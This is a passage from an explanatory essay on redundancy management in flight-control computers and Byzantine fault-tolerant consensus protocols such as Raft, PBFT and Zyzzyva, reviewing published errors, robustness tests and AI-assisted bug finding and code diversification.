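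The main design recommendation was that channels which vote or compare results must use *congruent* inputs, meaning that every channel uses the same value for any given sensor. On flight 44, if the channels had used a single agreed airspeed, they would all have let through the same amount of the pedal command. Mackall also advised against random, unmeasurable characteristics, such as unsynchronised operation, and thought the control laws should not need adjusting to suit the redundancy.

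The repairs support this diagnosis. At least six of the nine integration failures were fixed by making the channels vote on a software switch, so that they would all follow the same path.

The case against unsynchronised computers is less complete, because the programme had no synchronised version for comparison. Mackall fairly called the benefits of running them unsynchronised "postulated", but nobody measured how often lightning or interference would have upset a common clock. A common clock also doesn't ensure that the computers use the same input values, because a part with a Byzantine fault can still send them different ones. Preventing the computers from acting on those differing values requires a Byzantine agreement protocol.

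### The Space Shuttle and other aircraft

The Space Shuttle's designers had great difficulty with redundancy management, even though they took care to compare readings from the same moment. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* says they first planned to compare the redundant readings, discard any that differed too much from the others and take the middle value, but "virtually nothing" about this turned out to be simple.

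Setting the thresholds was one difficulty, as it had been on AFTI. The designers generally allowed each reading to be up to three standard deviations from normal, and two readings to differ by up to √2 times as much. If the noise follows a normal distribution, two healthy sensors will exceed that limit about once in 370 comparisons. At AFTI's rate of 64 comparisons a second, that would be a false alarm every six seconds. Requiring four bad comparisons in a row would reduce the rate to about one false alarm in nine years, but only if each comparison were independent of the last. On flight 44 the commands kept drifting apart, so waiting for a few more comparisons would not have helped.

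The rate gyros, which measure how fast the vehicle is turning, caused a different problem. In orbit the Shuttle hardly turned, so a healthy gyro read close to zero, and even with four gyros the computers could not tell it from one that had failed at zero. If two had failed this way and the Shuttle then began to turn, the computers might exclude the two that still worked. The first repair stopped this but made the system switch frequently between gyros. The switching acted as noise in the flight controls, so the thrusters burned significantly more fuel. The final repair worked, but NASA describes it as "immensely more complex" than the original approach.

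The Shuttle's 44 thrusters needed complicated logic of their own. They were arranged in four groups, any two of which could control the vehicle. The system had to recognise a thruster that would not fire, would not stop firing or was leaking, and then close the correct valves. It also had to allow for how the thrusters shared power supplies and computers. Engineers repeatedly refined and extended this logic as ground tests and flights exposed unexpected failures.

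John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, collected similar cases in *What FM can offer DFCS Design*, a set of slides on formal methods (FM) and digital flight control systems (DFCS). One case is the X-29, a research aircraft with one airspeed probe on the nose and two on the sides. Its computers used the nose probe unless its reading differed too much from those of the side probes. The allowed difference had to be large because the side probes were inaccurate in some flight conditions. At low speed, a nose probe that had failed and read zero could stay within that limit, and the aircraft would have become unstable. Simulation revealed the flaw after the aircraft had made 162 flights.

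On another research aircraft, HiMAT, the software detected a failure in one part of a redundant radio link and correctly carried on, but it then failed to lower the landing skids. The aircraft landed without them and suffered little damage.

Rushby also reports that participants in a 1988 NASA workshop on flight controls had never seen several independent faults cause a failure, which is the danger that calculations like qⁿ address. They had sometimes seen single points of failure, and suspected that "domino" failures, in which one fault sets off others, were the most common.

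### Comparison with aircraft in service

These cases are good evidence that redundancy management can be hard to get right, but much weaker evidence that it does more harm than good, because they come from research aircraft and the first reusable spacecraft. AFTI was meant partly to find such problems. Its engineers made 129 software changes in about a year, and the last failure that Mackall attributed to system integration came on flight 85 of 118.

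The AFTI aircraft still needed some form of redundancy, even though it had 15 false failures and only one real one. No false failure destroyed the aircraft, whereas the failure of its only computer might well have done so. At one failure per 6,200 hours, a single computer would fail about 1,600 times as often as a target of one loss of control in ten million hours allows. The test programme was too short to show the value of the spare computers, because a single computer would have had only about a 3% chance of failing in the programme's 175 flight hours. The useful lesson from AFTI is about how to manage redundancy.

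Airliners have a much longer record. Downer accepts that they generally turn out as safe as regulators predict. Their redundancy management can still go wrong, as it did on the 777 that pitched up near Perth. According to a table in Rushby's slides, 149 Airbus A310s had flown 810,000 hours by early 1988, more than 4,600 times AFTI's total. The A310 used paired digital computers for its autopilot and some rudder functions, but it was not a full fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the main control surfaces as electrical signals. The A320 was fully fly-by-wire, but it had only just entered service, with three aircraft and 2,000 flight hours.

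Flight hours alone are weak evidence that an accident is very rare. If a fleet flies for T hours without a certain kind of accident, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/T. For 810,000 hours, that limit is one accident per 270,000 hours. Supporting a claim of one per billion hours would take about three billion hours without such an accident. Certification doesn't supply the missing evidence. Johnson and Butler quote the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the A320, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify that the aircraft's software had no errors.

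A fair comparison with AFTI's false failures would use mature aircraft and count, per flight hour, how often the redundancy management handled a real failure correctly, how often it kept a faulty part and how often it excluded a healthy one. It would also need the consequences of each outcome, including good computers that mechanics replaced because of a false alarm. Mackall warned that false failures could lead to a considerable number of such replacements and keep aircraft on the ground. Fly-by-wire airliners have flown vastly more since AFTI, but their overall accident rate is unsuitable for this comparison because it also depends on engines, weather, maintenance and pilots. It also leaves out false failures that end in a safe landing, along with any replacements and time on the ground they cause.

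## What tolerating Byzantine faults requires beyond tolerating crashes

Mackall wanted all the flight computers to use the same value for each sensor, which requires them to agree on one. Keeping several copies of a database consistent poses the same problem. In both cases, the difficulty of reaching agreement depends on what a faulty computer might do.

Suppose a bank keeps an account balance on several *replicas*, computers that hold the same data and process the same requests in the same order. The order matters because a $50 deposit followed by 10% interest turns $100 into $165, while adding the interest first gives $160. Even if up to f replicas are faulty, the bank wants *safety*, meaning that correct replicas never disagree, and *liveness*, meaning that every request eventually gets an answer.

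### Replicas that stop

If all faults are fail-stop, f + 1 replicas are enough, because the working replicas can reliably detect each failure and continue without the failed replica. Even a single surviving replica can still serve customers.

On an ordinary network, a crashed replica looks the same as a slow one. If two replicas lose contact and both carry on, one may record a deposit that the other never receives. If both wait, one real crash stops the service. The usual solution is to act only when a majority agrees. To survive f crashes, n replicas must be able to act when only n − f respond, and any two groups of that size must share a member so that they can't make conflicting decisions. This requires 2(n − f) > n, so n must be at least 2f + 1, which is three replicas for one crash and five for two.

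Raft, a protocol that Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014) describe in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, works this way. With three replicas, one acts as leader, and a deposit goes through as follows:

1. The client sends the deposit to the leader.
2. The leader adds it to its log and sends it to the two followers.
3. Each follower adds it to its own log and acknowledges it.
4. After one acknowledgement, two of the three replicas have the deposit, so it counts as committed. The leader carries it out and answers the client. The followers learn that it is committed from the leader's later messages.

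The replicas exchange four messages, two in each direction. If a follower receives no message from the leader for a randomly chosen time, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds, it starts an election and needs votes from a majority of replicas to win. Each replica votes only once per election, and never for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. A committed deposit is already in the logs of a majority, so any majority of voters includes at least one replica that has the deposit and will not vote for a candidate that lacks it.

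Voters know only from the candidate's own report how up to date its log is. That is enough if replicas fail only by stopping, but a Byzantine replica could send a false report, win the election and overwrite committed deposits.

### Why three replicas cannot handle one liar

Engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them until 1980, when Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed otherwise in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. The same three researchers named the problem in 1982 in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors.

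In the bank's version, replica A sends a balance to B and C, which then compare what they received. Correct replicas must all use the same balance, and if A is correct, it must be the one A sent. Consider two situations:

- **C is faulty.** A sends $100 to both. C falsely reports to B that A sent $50. B must use $100, because A is correct.
- **A is faulty.** A sends $100 to B and $50 to C. C truthfully reports to B that A sent $50.

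B receives the same messages in both situations, so it must use $100 in both. But when A is faulty, C receives $50 from A and a report of $100 from B, so by the same argument it must use $50. B and C are both correct but disagree, and no other rule can prevent this because B has no other information to tell the two situations apart.

A fourth replica, D, solves the problem. A sends the balance to B, C and D. Each then passes the value it received to the other two and uses the majority value. If D is faulty, B has $100 from A, $100 from C and an arbitrary value from D, so it uses $100. If A is faulty and sends each of them a different balance, B, C and D still end up with the same three values, so any fixed rule for choosing among them gives the same result.

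Tolerating f faulty replicas generally requires 3f + 1 replicas in total. If 3f were enough, three computers could tolerate one faulty computer by each simulating a third of the replicas, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues give this argument but warn readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results and knew of no area of mathematics or computer science where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors.

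### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether it was altered. With signatures, C could no longer invent a message from A. If A signed two different balances, B and C could exchange them, see that A was faulty and both use an agreed default. Three replicas can then agree even if one is faulty. Lamport and colleagues give an algorithm with signatures that produces agreement for any number of faulty replicas. A client that takes a majority of the replicas' answers still needs 2f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, because the correct answers must outnumber the wrong ones.

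These results assume that replicas can tell when a message is missing, which requires a known limit on message delays and closely synchronised clocks. Lamport and colleagues note that keeping clocks synchronised when some may be faulty is as difficult as the original problem. The internet has no reliable limit on delays, and a signature cannot show whether a silent replica has crashed or its message is still on the way.

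*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro's 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT, explains that in a network with no limit on message delay, tolerating f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 replicas, even with signatures. Suppose three replicas, A, B and C, must survive one fault. A customer deposits $50 while C is slow, and A and B confirm it. Later A is slow, and the customer asks B and C for the balance. C never received the deposit. B is faulty and presents the old balance with its old, genuine signatures, which prove only that the balance was once correct.

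The same example gives the general bound. A deposit may reach only n − f replicas, and a later query may reach a different n − f. The two groups may share only n − 2f replicas, and f of those may be faulty. At least one shared replica must be correct, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

### PBFT when the leader works

Castro's protocol, developed with his supervisor Barbara Liskov, usually goes by the name PBFT. In its simplest version the replicas sign every message. For f = 1 there are four replicas, one *primary* that acts as leader and three *backups*. A deposit goes through five steps:

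1. **Request.** The client signs the deposit and sends it to the primary, with a timestamp so that the replicas don't carry it out twice.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the deposit a sequence number, say 7, and sends it to the three backups.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup checks that it has not already accepted a different request as number 7. It then sends its agreement to the other three replicas.
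4. **Commit.** A replica that has the pre-prepare message and matching prepare messages from two backups (possibly including itself) holds a *prepared certificate*. It reports this to the other three replicas.
5. **Reply.** A replica that has three matching commit messages, counting its own, carries out the deposit once it has finished all earlier requests, and answers the client. The client accepts a result when two replicas have sent the same one, because at least one of them must be correct.

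The prepare step protects against a primary that sends different requests to different backups. Any two groups of three replicas out of four share at least two members, at least one of which is correct, and a correct replica agrees to only one request as number 7. So two different requests cannot both get certificates for that number under the same primary. Raft needs no such step because a leader that can only crash never sends conflicting requests.

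The commit step deals with a change of primary. Suppose one replica carried out the deposit as soon as it had a certificate, and the primary was then replaced. The new primary might not learn about the certificate and might assign number 7 to a withdrawal instead. To avoid this, each PBFT replica waits to carry out a request until three replicas report having certificates for it.

With four replicas, PBFT sends 3 messages between replicas in the pre-prepare step, 3 × 3 = 9 in the prepare step and 4 × 3 = 12 in the commit step, for a total of 24. Raft sends four with three replicas. If all n replicas are working, PBFT sends 2n(n − 1) messages and Raft sends 2(n − 1).

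| Faults to survive | Replicas in Raft | Messages in Raft | Replicas in PBFT | Messages in PBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 84 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 180 |

PBFT's overhead is lower in practice than the counts suggest because it can handle many requests in one batch. In Castro's own tests, a file system built on PBFT ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file systems without replicas.

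The bound does not protect against common-cause failures, such as a bug that all four replicas share. Castro acknowledges that replication provides little benefit when failures are strongly correlated.

### Replacing the leader

A *view* is a period with one primary, and a *view change* replaces a primary that the replicas suspect is faulty. In PBFT, each backup starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the backup executes the request, the backup stops work in the current view and sends the other replicas a view-change message.

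The other replicas cannot take this message at its word, so it must contain proof of

- the backup's latest *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the data, in the form of matching signed summaries from two replicas
- every later request for which the backup holds a prepared certificate, in the form of the certificate itself.

The next primary has to prove that its plan for the new view is correct. It collects three valid view-change messages, counting its own, and works through the sequence numbers after the latest proven checkpoint. For each number, it must propose the request whose certificate comes from the most recent view, or a request that does nothing if there is no certificate. It sends the plan and the view-change messages to the backups, and each backup repeats the calculation before accepting the plan.

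A committed deposit survives a view change because three replicas had certificates for it, and at least two of those replicas are correct. Any three view-change messages must therefore include one from a correct replica with a certificate. The new primary cannot alter that message without invalidating the signature, and if the primary leaves the deposit out of the plan, the backups will detect the omission when they do the calculation themselves.

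Further rules keep the replicas from changing primaries forever. A single faulty backup cannot force a view change, which takes at least two replicas to start. Replicas take turns as primary in a fixed order, so faulty ones can hold the position for at most f views in a row. If a new view also fails to make progress, the replicas double the time they wait before trying the next.

### Where the extra difficulty comes from

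Any message may be false, so much of what PBFT adds is evidence that one replica can show to another. Small changes in this evidence can have large effects elsewhere.

Castro replaced signatures with *message authentication codes*, which are much faster to compute. Two replicas that share a secret key can use such a code to check each other's messages, but neither can prove to a third where a message came from. Normal operation hardly changed, but the view change, which almost never runs, needed what Castro calls "significant and subtle changes", because a replica might now hold a certificate and be unable to prove this to the others. Replicas had to keep a record of which requests they had agreed to in earlier views and confirm each other's view-change messages.

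Clients can be faulty too. With authentication codes, a client can send a request that some replicas can verify and others cannot, which could leave the system stuck. PBFT therefore lets a backup accept a request that it cannot verify itself once enough other replicas have accepted it. Faulty clients could still force view changes. Castro's implementation did not prevent this, but he thought it was not very serious because view changes were fast. Replication also cannot stop a client with permission to change data from writing bad data, which all the replicas will then store.

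Timers cause a different problem. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no protocol can guarantee both safety and liveness, except randomised ones that answer only with high probability. PBFT relies on timing only for liveness, so a delay can hold up an answer but not make it wrong. Someone still has to choose how long a backup waits. If the timer is too short, the backups remove a healthy primary, which is a false trip, and if it is too long, clients wait for a faulty one. Some earlier protocols also relied on timers for safety, and expelled replicas that seemed too slow. An attacker could delay correct replicas until the others expelled them, and Castro says delaying a replica is generally easier than taking control of it.

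The hardest parts of the correctness argument thus concern code that may not run for months. *The Next 700 BFT Protocols* (Aublin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2014) reports that each Byzantine-fault-tolerant (BFT) implementation examined had around 20,000 lines of C++, and that changes meant to speed up the common case sometimes strongly affected other parts, such as the view change. Aublin and colleagues knew of only one complete proof for such a protocol, the 35-page proof for PBFT. They had some reason to stress the difficulty of existing protocols, because they were proposing a simpler way to build BFT protocols, but Castro also calls such algorithms subtle and gives that as a reason for proving them correct.

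Protocols that tolerate only crashes are also difficult. Ongaro and Ousterhout designed Raft because they found its main predecessor, Paxos, so hard that they needed almost a year to understand it. Raft also has timers and a rarely used election procedure. PBFT has to do the same jobs even though any message might be false, and errors in published protocols and code suggest that this makes it noticeably harder to get right.

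### One fault, two faults or four

Tolerating Byzantine faults can also reduce the number of simpler faults a system tolerates. *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (Owre, Rushby and colleagues, 1995) illustrates this with a five-channel flight-control system. The paper distinguishes Byzantine faults from *symmetric* faults, in which a channel sends the same wrong value to all the others, and *manifest* faults, which every working channel can detect.

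| How the five channels treat faults | Simultaneous faults they survive |
|---|---|
| Treat every fault as Byzantine | 1 |
| Take a majority vote, if all faults are symmetric | 2 |
| Ignore obviously faulty channels, if all faults are manifest | 4 |

The fifth channel adds nothing to the number of Byzantine faults that the system can survive, because surviving two at once takes seven channels.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of five channels fails during a flight with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and count the system as failed whenever there are more faults than it is guaranteed to survive. A system that treats every fault as Byzantine fails if two or more channels do, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Majority voting fails if three or more do, about 1 in 100 million, as long as no fault is Byzantine. But if a share b of all faults is Byzantine and any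 one of them defeats the vote, that adds about 5 × 0.001 × b to the probability of failure. The two designs are then equally safe when b is about 0.002, or one fault in 500. Voting is safer below that share and the Byzantine algorithm is safer above it, but few designers know how often Byzantine faults occur.

Designers could instead have the system switch off each faulty channel before the next one fails. Five channels can then survive two Byzantine faults in succession. But this brings back the kind of redundancy management that caused so much trouble on AFTI. Owre and colleagues warn that it adds considerable complexity, and that the resulting design faults can make the whole system less reliable. They note that redundancy management can account for half of the software in a flight-control system.

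### Hybrid fault models

A *hybrid fault model* distinguishes Byzantine, symmetric and manifest faults and allows for all three at the same time. The algorithm uses whatever the channels can detect about each fault. Owre and colleagues credit the idea to MAFT, a fault-tolerant computer from a manufacturer of flight-control systems.

Suppose that channel A sends a sensor reading of 100 to B, C, D and E, and that D and E are dead. In the standard algorithm, which treats every fault as Byzantine, the channels replace each missing message with a default value, say 0. B then has 100 from A, 100 from C and two zeros. Because the vote is tied, B falls back on the default of 0 and discards the correct reading, and C does the same. If B and C leave missing values out of the vote instead, both get 100. They also get 100 if D is dead and E is Byzantine, because the two correct readings outvote whatever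 E sends.

The algorithm has to ignore a silent channel but count a working channel's report that it received nothing. Suppose that A is dead and E is Byzantine. B, C and D correctly report that they received nothing from A. If the channels leave out those reports as well, only E's values are left, and E can send a different one to each channel.

Cases like this make hybrid algorithms harder to verify. Thambidurai and Park's algorithm, the first hybrid one for distributing readings, had a published proof, but *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (Lincoln and Rushby, 1993) showed that it was wrong. *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Clock Synchronization Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (Rushby, 1994) extended a clock algorithm in the same way. The extended algorithm tolerated more faults of certain kinds and no fewer Byzantine ones, but the extra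 cases complicated an already intricate proof, so Rushby had a computer check it.

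## Evidence that Byzantine-tolerant designs are harder to build correctly

Researchers have found mistakes in published proofs about Byzantine faults, in Byzantine-tolerant protocols, and in the programs that implement them. Most of these researchers looked only at Byzantine-tolerant designs, so their findings are good evidence of how such designs go wrong but much weaker evidence that they go wrong more often than crash-tolerant ones.

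### Published proofs

Flight computers that vote need clocks that stay close together, even when a faulty clock shows each computer a different time. Lamport and Melliar-Smith published an algorithm for this, in which each computer regularly reads all the clocks, replaces any reading too far from its own with its own, and takes the average. Lamport was one of the three researchers who had warned readers to distrust informal reasoning about such problems. Owre and colleagues report that researchers at SRI International later put the published argument through a proof checker, a program that accepts a step only if it follows strictly from earlier ones. They found flaws in the proof of the main theorem and in the statements or proofs of all but one of the lemmas (the intermediate results).

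The researchers found no fault in the algorithm itself. After a couple of months and about 200 lemmas, they had a proof that the checker accepted and that was simpler than the original. Bill Young, at another company, then repeated the work with a different tool and found a small defect in this proof too, a remaining assumption that could not hold for clocks that keep perfect time.

Thambidurai and Park's hybrid algorithm, by contrast, was wrong, and so was SRI's first attempt to repair it. The checker accepted the proof of the repaired version because of a mistake in the specification. The vote was supposed to exclude only recognisable errors, but the specification excluded every value from an obviously faulty channel, even if the value looked valid. The proof therefore relied on information about which channels were faulty, which a real voter does not have. Patrick Lincoln noticed the mistake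 a couple of days later.

Flaws in nearly every lemma of a paper by leading experts suggest that reasoning about Byzantine faults is unusually error-prone, even though a proof checker will find gaps in many handwritten proofs on other subjects. Formal methods also uncover mistakes in ordinary designs. SRI found two previously unknown errors in the microcode of an ordinary avionics processor when it wrote a formal specification of the processor.

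### A ten-year-old error in Zyzzyva

Zyzzyva is a Byzantine-tolerant protocol from 2007 that its designers built for speed. In PBFT, the replicas agree on the order of requests before they carry them out. In Zyzzyva, they carry out each request as soon as the primary gives it a number, and the client checks whether their replies match. With four replicas, a request can become final in two ways:

- The client receives four matching replies.
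- The client receives only three, combines them into a *commit certificate* and sends this to the replicas. The request is final once three replicas acknowledge it.

In Zyzzyva, a new primary collects reports from three replicas to work out which requests may already be final. A request with four matching replies will appear in at least two of the reports, and one that became final the slower way will appear with its certificate. If the two kinds of evidence conflict, the new primary follows the certificate.

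Abraham, Gueta and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, showed that this rule can undo a request that was already final. Suppose replica 1 is faulty, and one bank customer requests a deposit while another requests a withdrawal.

1. **View 1.** Replica 1 is the primary. It sends the deposit to replicas 2 and 3 as request number 1, but sends the withdrawal to replica 4 under the same number. The first customer's computer gets matching replies from replicas 1, 2 and 3 and makes a certificate for the deposit, which reaches only replica 1. Messages then slow down, and the replicas change primary.
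2. **View 2.** Replica 2 is the primary and collects reports from itself, replica 1 and replica 4. It has the deposit as number 1, and replica 4 has the withdrawal. Replica 1 hides its certificate and falsely reports the withdrawal. Two reports now match, so the withdrawal becomes number 1. All four replicas carry it out, and the second customer gets four matching replies.
3. **View 3.** Messages slow down again. Replica 3 is the primary and collects reports from itself, replica 1 and replica 4. Replicas 3 and 4 report the withdrawal, but replica 1 now produces its old certificate for the deposit. The certificate takes priority, so the replicas undo the withdrawal and carry out the deposit as number 1.

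The bank has now confirmed two different requests as number 1, although only one of the four replicas was faulty and Zyzzyva was supposed to tolerate one. In this example, giving priority to evidence from the most recent view, as PBFT does, would have preserved the withdrawal. A second example in the same note shows that Zyzzyva's rule of choosing whichever of two certificates has the longer list of requests can fail.

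The error was easy to miss because the two kinds of evidence conflict only if a primary sends different requests to different replicas, so tests in which replicas only crash would never reveal it. Two of Zyzzyva's designers, Lorenzo Alvisi and Rama Kotla, contributed to the note that exposed the error ten years later. By then, UpRight's developers had adopted Zyzzyva's view change for their library, which was intended for serious engineering use.

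The same note reports the opposite mistake in FaB, an earlier fast protocol. FaB's rules for a new primary are too strict, so the protocol can get stuck, which violates liveness instead of safety. This failure also requires only four replicas and one or two view changes.

*Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Abraham, Gueta and Malkhi, 2018), a follow-up with repaired designs, traces the difficulty to combining a fast route to a decision with a recovery route. AZyzzyva, one of the protocols that Aublin and colleagues built, keeps the two routes separate. If the fast route fails, the replicas run an ordinary protocol such as PBFT for a fixed number of requests and then switch back. According to the 2017 note, AZyzzyva does not have Zyzzyva's flaw, but its recovery takes more steps. So the errors in Zyzzyva and FaB came from trying to make Byzantine tolerance fast, and a slower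 design could have avoided them.

### What one faulty client did

A protocol that remains safe is still useless if it stops responding. In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) tested how well four existing systems kept working when a client or replica misbehaved. They ran the original developers' code on one cluster of computers, where possible in configurations meant to survive one faulty replica, and compared it with their own system, Aardvark. Four of the five researchers had helped design Zyzzyva, one of the four existing systems, so they were criticising their own earlier work as well as other people's.

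The table gives completed requests per second. In the flooding tests, one machine bombarded the replicas with 9-kilobyte messages.

| System | No faults | Malformed or conflicting requests | Client floods network | Primary delays requests by 100 ms | Replica floods network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 | crash | 1,097 | 251 |
| Q/U | 23,850 | 0 | 23,110 | no primary | 19,275 |
| HQ | 7,629 | could not be tested | 4,470 | not tested | crash |
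| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 | crash | crash | 0 |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 | 7,873 | 37,903 | 11,706 |

The zeros in the third column have different causes. PBFT and Zyzzyva both rely on message authentication codes. *BFT*, a position paper by Clement, Marchetti and colleagues, reports that a laptop processor could compute over 500,000 of these codes a second but could check only 6,455 signatures. A client attaches a separate code for each replica. In the test, the faulty client attached a valid code for the primary replica and invalid ones for the backups, so the primary accepted a request that the backups could not verify.

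PBFT's remedy is to change the primary, which Castro had expected to cause only minor disruption. But in the test the replicas kept changing primaries, and the researchers never saw the experiment finish. Zyzzyva has a procedure for settling the dispute, but its developers had not finished implementing it.

Twenty correct clients making conflicting requests were enough to reduce Q/U's throughput to zero. Q/U has no primary, and clients whose requests conflict have to back off and try again later. A single faulty client could also crash Q/U's servers by repeatedly asking to open connections. Clement and colleagues could not test HQ with inconsistent authentication codes because its developers had not written the code for handling them.

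PBFT's collapse is an induced failure because the checks that protect its backups against a primary that sends false messages also gave the faulty client a way to stop the service. Raft's followers accept requests from the leader without checking them, so a client cannot make them disagree with the leader about whether a request is genuine.

The results in the other columns are weaker evidence about Byzantine tolerance. A flood of messages can overwhelm almost any server, and the researchers attribute the flooding results to the prototypes, not the protocols. The slow primary is a weakness of the protocols themselves, because a primary can delay every request and still act before the timer that would remove it expires. A slow primary cut PBFT's throughput to less than 2% of its peak. But a slow Raft leader also stays in place as long as it keeps sending messages, and the tests included no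 crash-tolerant system for comparison.

Unfinished code is also ambiguous evidence that a design is hard to build correctly. Clement and colleagues suggest that the missing steps were hard to implement, easy to overlook, or both. But developers of research prototypes wanted to show how fast their systems ran when nothing was wrong, and had little reason to finish code that those tests would not run.

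### What Aardvark kept and gave up

Aardvark keeps PBFT's number of replicas, its three rounds of messages and its procedure for changing the primary. It differs mainly in three ways.

Clients sign their requests, so all correct replicas reach the same conclusion about whether a request is genuine. To stop faulty clients from wasting the replicas' time with bad signatures, each request also carries an authentication code, which the replica checks first. If the code is valid but the signature is not, ordinary corruption in transit cannot explain the mismatch, so the replica ignores the client for ten minutes.

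Each Aardvark replica also has a separate network card for every other replica and one for clients, with separate queues, so a flood from one source cannot crowd out the messages that replicas need from each other. This design gives up the hardware feature that sends one message to all replicas at once.

Aardvark's replicas replace the primary regularly. A new primary must reach 90% of the best throughput seen over the last few views, and after a five-second grace period the requirement rises by 1% at each checkpoint, so every primary eventually fails to meet it, including healthy ones. Many of these replacements are in effect false trips, which the designers accepted because a view change takes only about as much work as agreeing on one more batch of requests. Turning off the regular replacements raised Aardvark's peak throughput by only about 3%.

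Signatures reduce throughput far more. Aardvark peaked at 38,667 requests a second with them, about 41% below Zyzzyva's peak, and reached 57,405 without them. However, these requests involved no real work. If each request took 100 microseconds to carry out, PBFT would manage about 8,600 a second, and a protocol with twice PBFT's overhead would still manage about 7,600. A request that arrives during a view change can also wait much longer than usual, although 99.99% of requests took less than 15 milliseconds.

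The position paper reports different peak speeds, with Aardvark slightly ahead of PBFT, so it is uncertain exactly how much Aardvark's robustness slows it down. In both sets of tests, malformed requests reduced the throughput of PBFT and Zyzzyva to zero.

Aardvark's designers chose both the defences and the attacks used to test them, and an independent team might have found other attacks. They also added thresholds that someone has to set. For example, Aardvark disconnects a replica that sends 20 times as many messages as any other. Throughput tests are also poor at finding safety errors. In 2009 Clement and colleagues wrote that existing systems could survive Byzantine faults without losing safety, but this was not true of Zyzzyva.

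### Errors in working code

An implementation can contain bugs even if its protocol is correct. *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) describes two previously unpublished bugs in Themis, an implementation of PBFT. In the first, the code that reads incoming messages did not properly check who had sent them, so a faulty replica could impersonate others, even though PBFT depends on counting votes from different replicas. A test with only correct replicas would not have revealed this bug, because correct replicas never impersonate each other. In the second, a client miscalculated how many matching replies it needed.

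Testing for such errors requires replicas that misbehave. *Twins* (2020), by Bano, Sonnino and colleagues, describes a simple way to produce some of this behaviour without writing malicious code. The tester runs two copies of one replica under the same identity, gives them different inputs and controls which other replicas each can reach. Both copies follow the protocol, but to the others they look like one replica that contradicts itself. The method reproduced the Zyzzyva attack with four replicas, although a known attack is easier to reproduce than to discover. Because both copies run correct code, the method would not produce faults like the malformed authentication codes in the 2009 tests.

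*Agora* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to look for bugs in crash-tolerant and Byzantine-tolerant systems. One agent proposes situations that might break a protocol, another writes and runs tests, and a third coordinates them. The researchers ran Agora on four open-source programs with four AI models, for three hours per experiment. They also tested the same models in a simpler set-up with a single agent. Agora looked for errors in the protocol's logic, while the single agents found only simpler coding errors.

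| Program | Faults tolerated | Used in production | Logic errors (Agora) | Coding errors (single agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| etcd's Raft | crash | yes | 1 | 4 |
| EPaxos | crash | no | 9 | 7 |
| HotStuff | Byzantine | no | 4 | 11 |
| Sui's BullShark | Byzantine | yes | 1 | 0 |

The crash-tolerant programs had ten logic errors and the Byzantine-tolerant ones had five. Each group had eleven coding errors. The maturity of the code seems to matter more than the kind of fault it tolerates, since the two production programs had one logic error each and the two research programs had thirteen between them. But four programs are far too few to separate the effect of maturity from that of fault type.

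In one of the EPaxos errors, as in Zyzzyva, the recovery route loses a decision made on the fast route, although no replica has to send false messages. EPaxos has no fixed leader, and a replica can commit a command quickly if enough others accept it without finding a conflict. Suppose that replica 0 commits command A with replica 1's support, carries it out and crashes before telling the others. Replica 2 then proposes B, which conflicts with A, and replica 1 accepts it. When replica 1 tries to recover A, it recalculates which commands must come before A, finds B and puts B first. Replica 0 has already carried out A without B, so its data no longer match the other replicas' data.

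Two other errors occur because the programs don't save information they need after a restart, a problem unrelated to the choice between crash and Byzantine tolerance. The EPaxos program does not save which commands it has carried out, so after a restart it can carry them out twice. The HotStuff program keeps the block that a replica has promised to build on only in memory. A restart erases that promise, and a faulty leader can then get the replica's vote for a version of history that leaves out later blocks.

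The count of fifteen is open to some doubt because Liu and colleagues themselves judged which of Agora's 46 reports were genuine. They accepted 34, many of which described the same errors. Some of the accepted cases are debatable. In one EPaxos example, two of five replicas crash permanently and a third restarts with an empty log, but a crash-tolerant system with five replicas is guaranteed to survive only two failures.

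### When all replicas run the same program

Even a correct protocol and a generous f are no help against a bug that all the replicas share.

Suppose each of four replicas has a 1% chance per year of an attacker taking it over through a bug. If the replicas have unrelated bugs, the attacker has about a 0.06% chance of taking over two or more, which is enough to defeat the protocol. If they share the same bug, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single computer. The bank would have paid for three extra replicas and a complicated protocol without gaining any protection against that attacker.

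Few organisations can afford N-version programming for something as complicated as a Byzantine-tolerant protocol. Even Ethereum, a blockchain that handles billions of dollars, has only a handful of independently written versions of its software. PatchyBFT instead uses AI models to rewrite an existing program one function at a time. Vogel and colleagues applied it to implementations of PBFT, HotStuff and Raft, and replaced up to 65% of the lines of code. A successful rewrite of a function cost less than ten cents.

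Each rewrite has to compile, pass the program's tests and differ from the original in both source code and compiled form. It then has to work in one replica alongside three unmodified ones. Only 6.5% of the rewrites from freely available models and 19.4% of those from a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pass every check.

The rewriting also caused failures. In simulations with four differently rewritten PBFT replicas, the researchers first found three faulty functions that had passed every earlier check. After they removed these, the view change still failed in three of 100 runs because of particular combinations of three functions, each of which had worked when tested separately. They excluded four more functions, and all 100 runs then succeeded. In a separate 24-hour test, the system handled about 3.3 billion requests without a fault.

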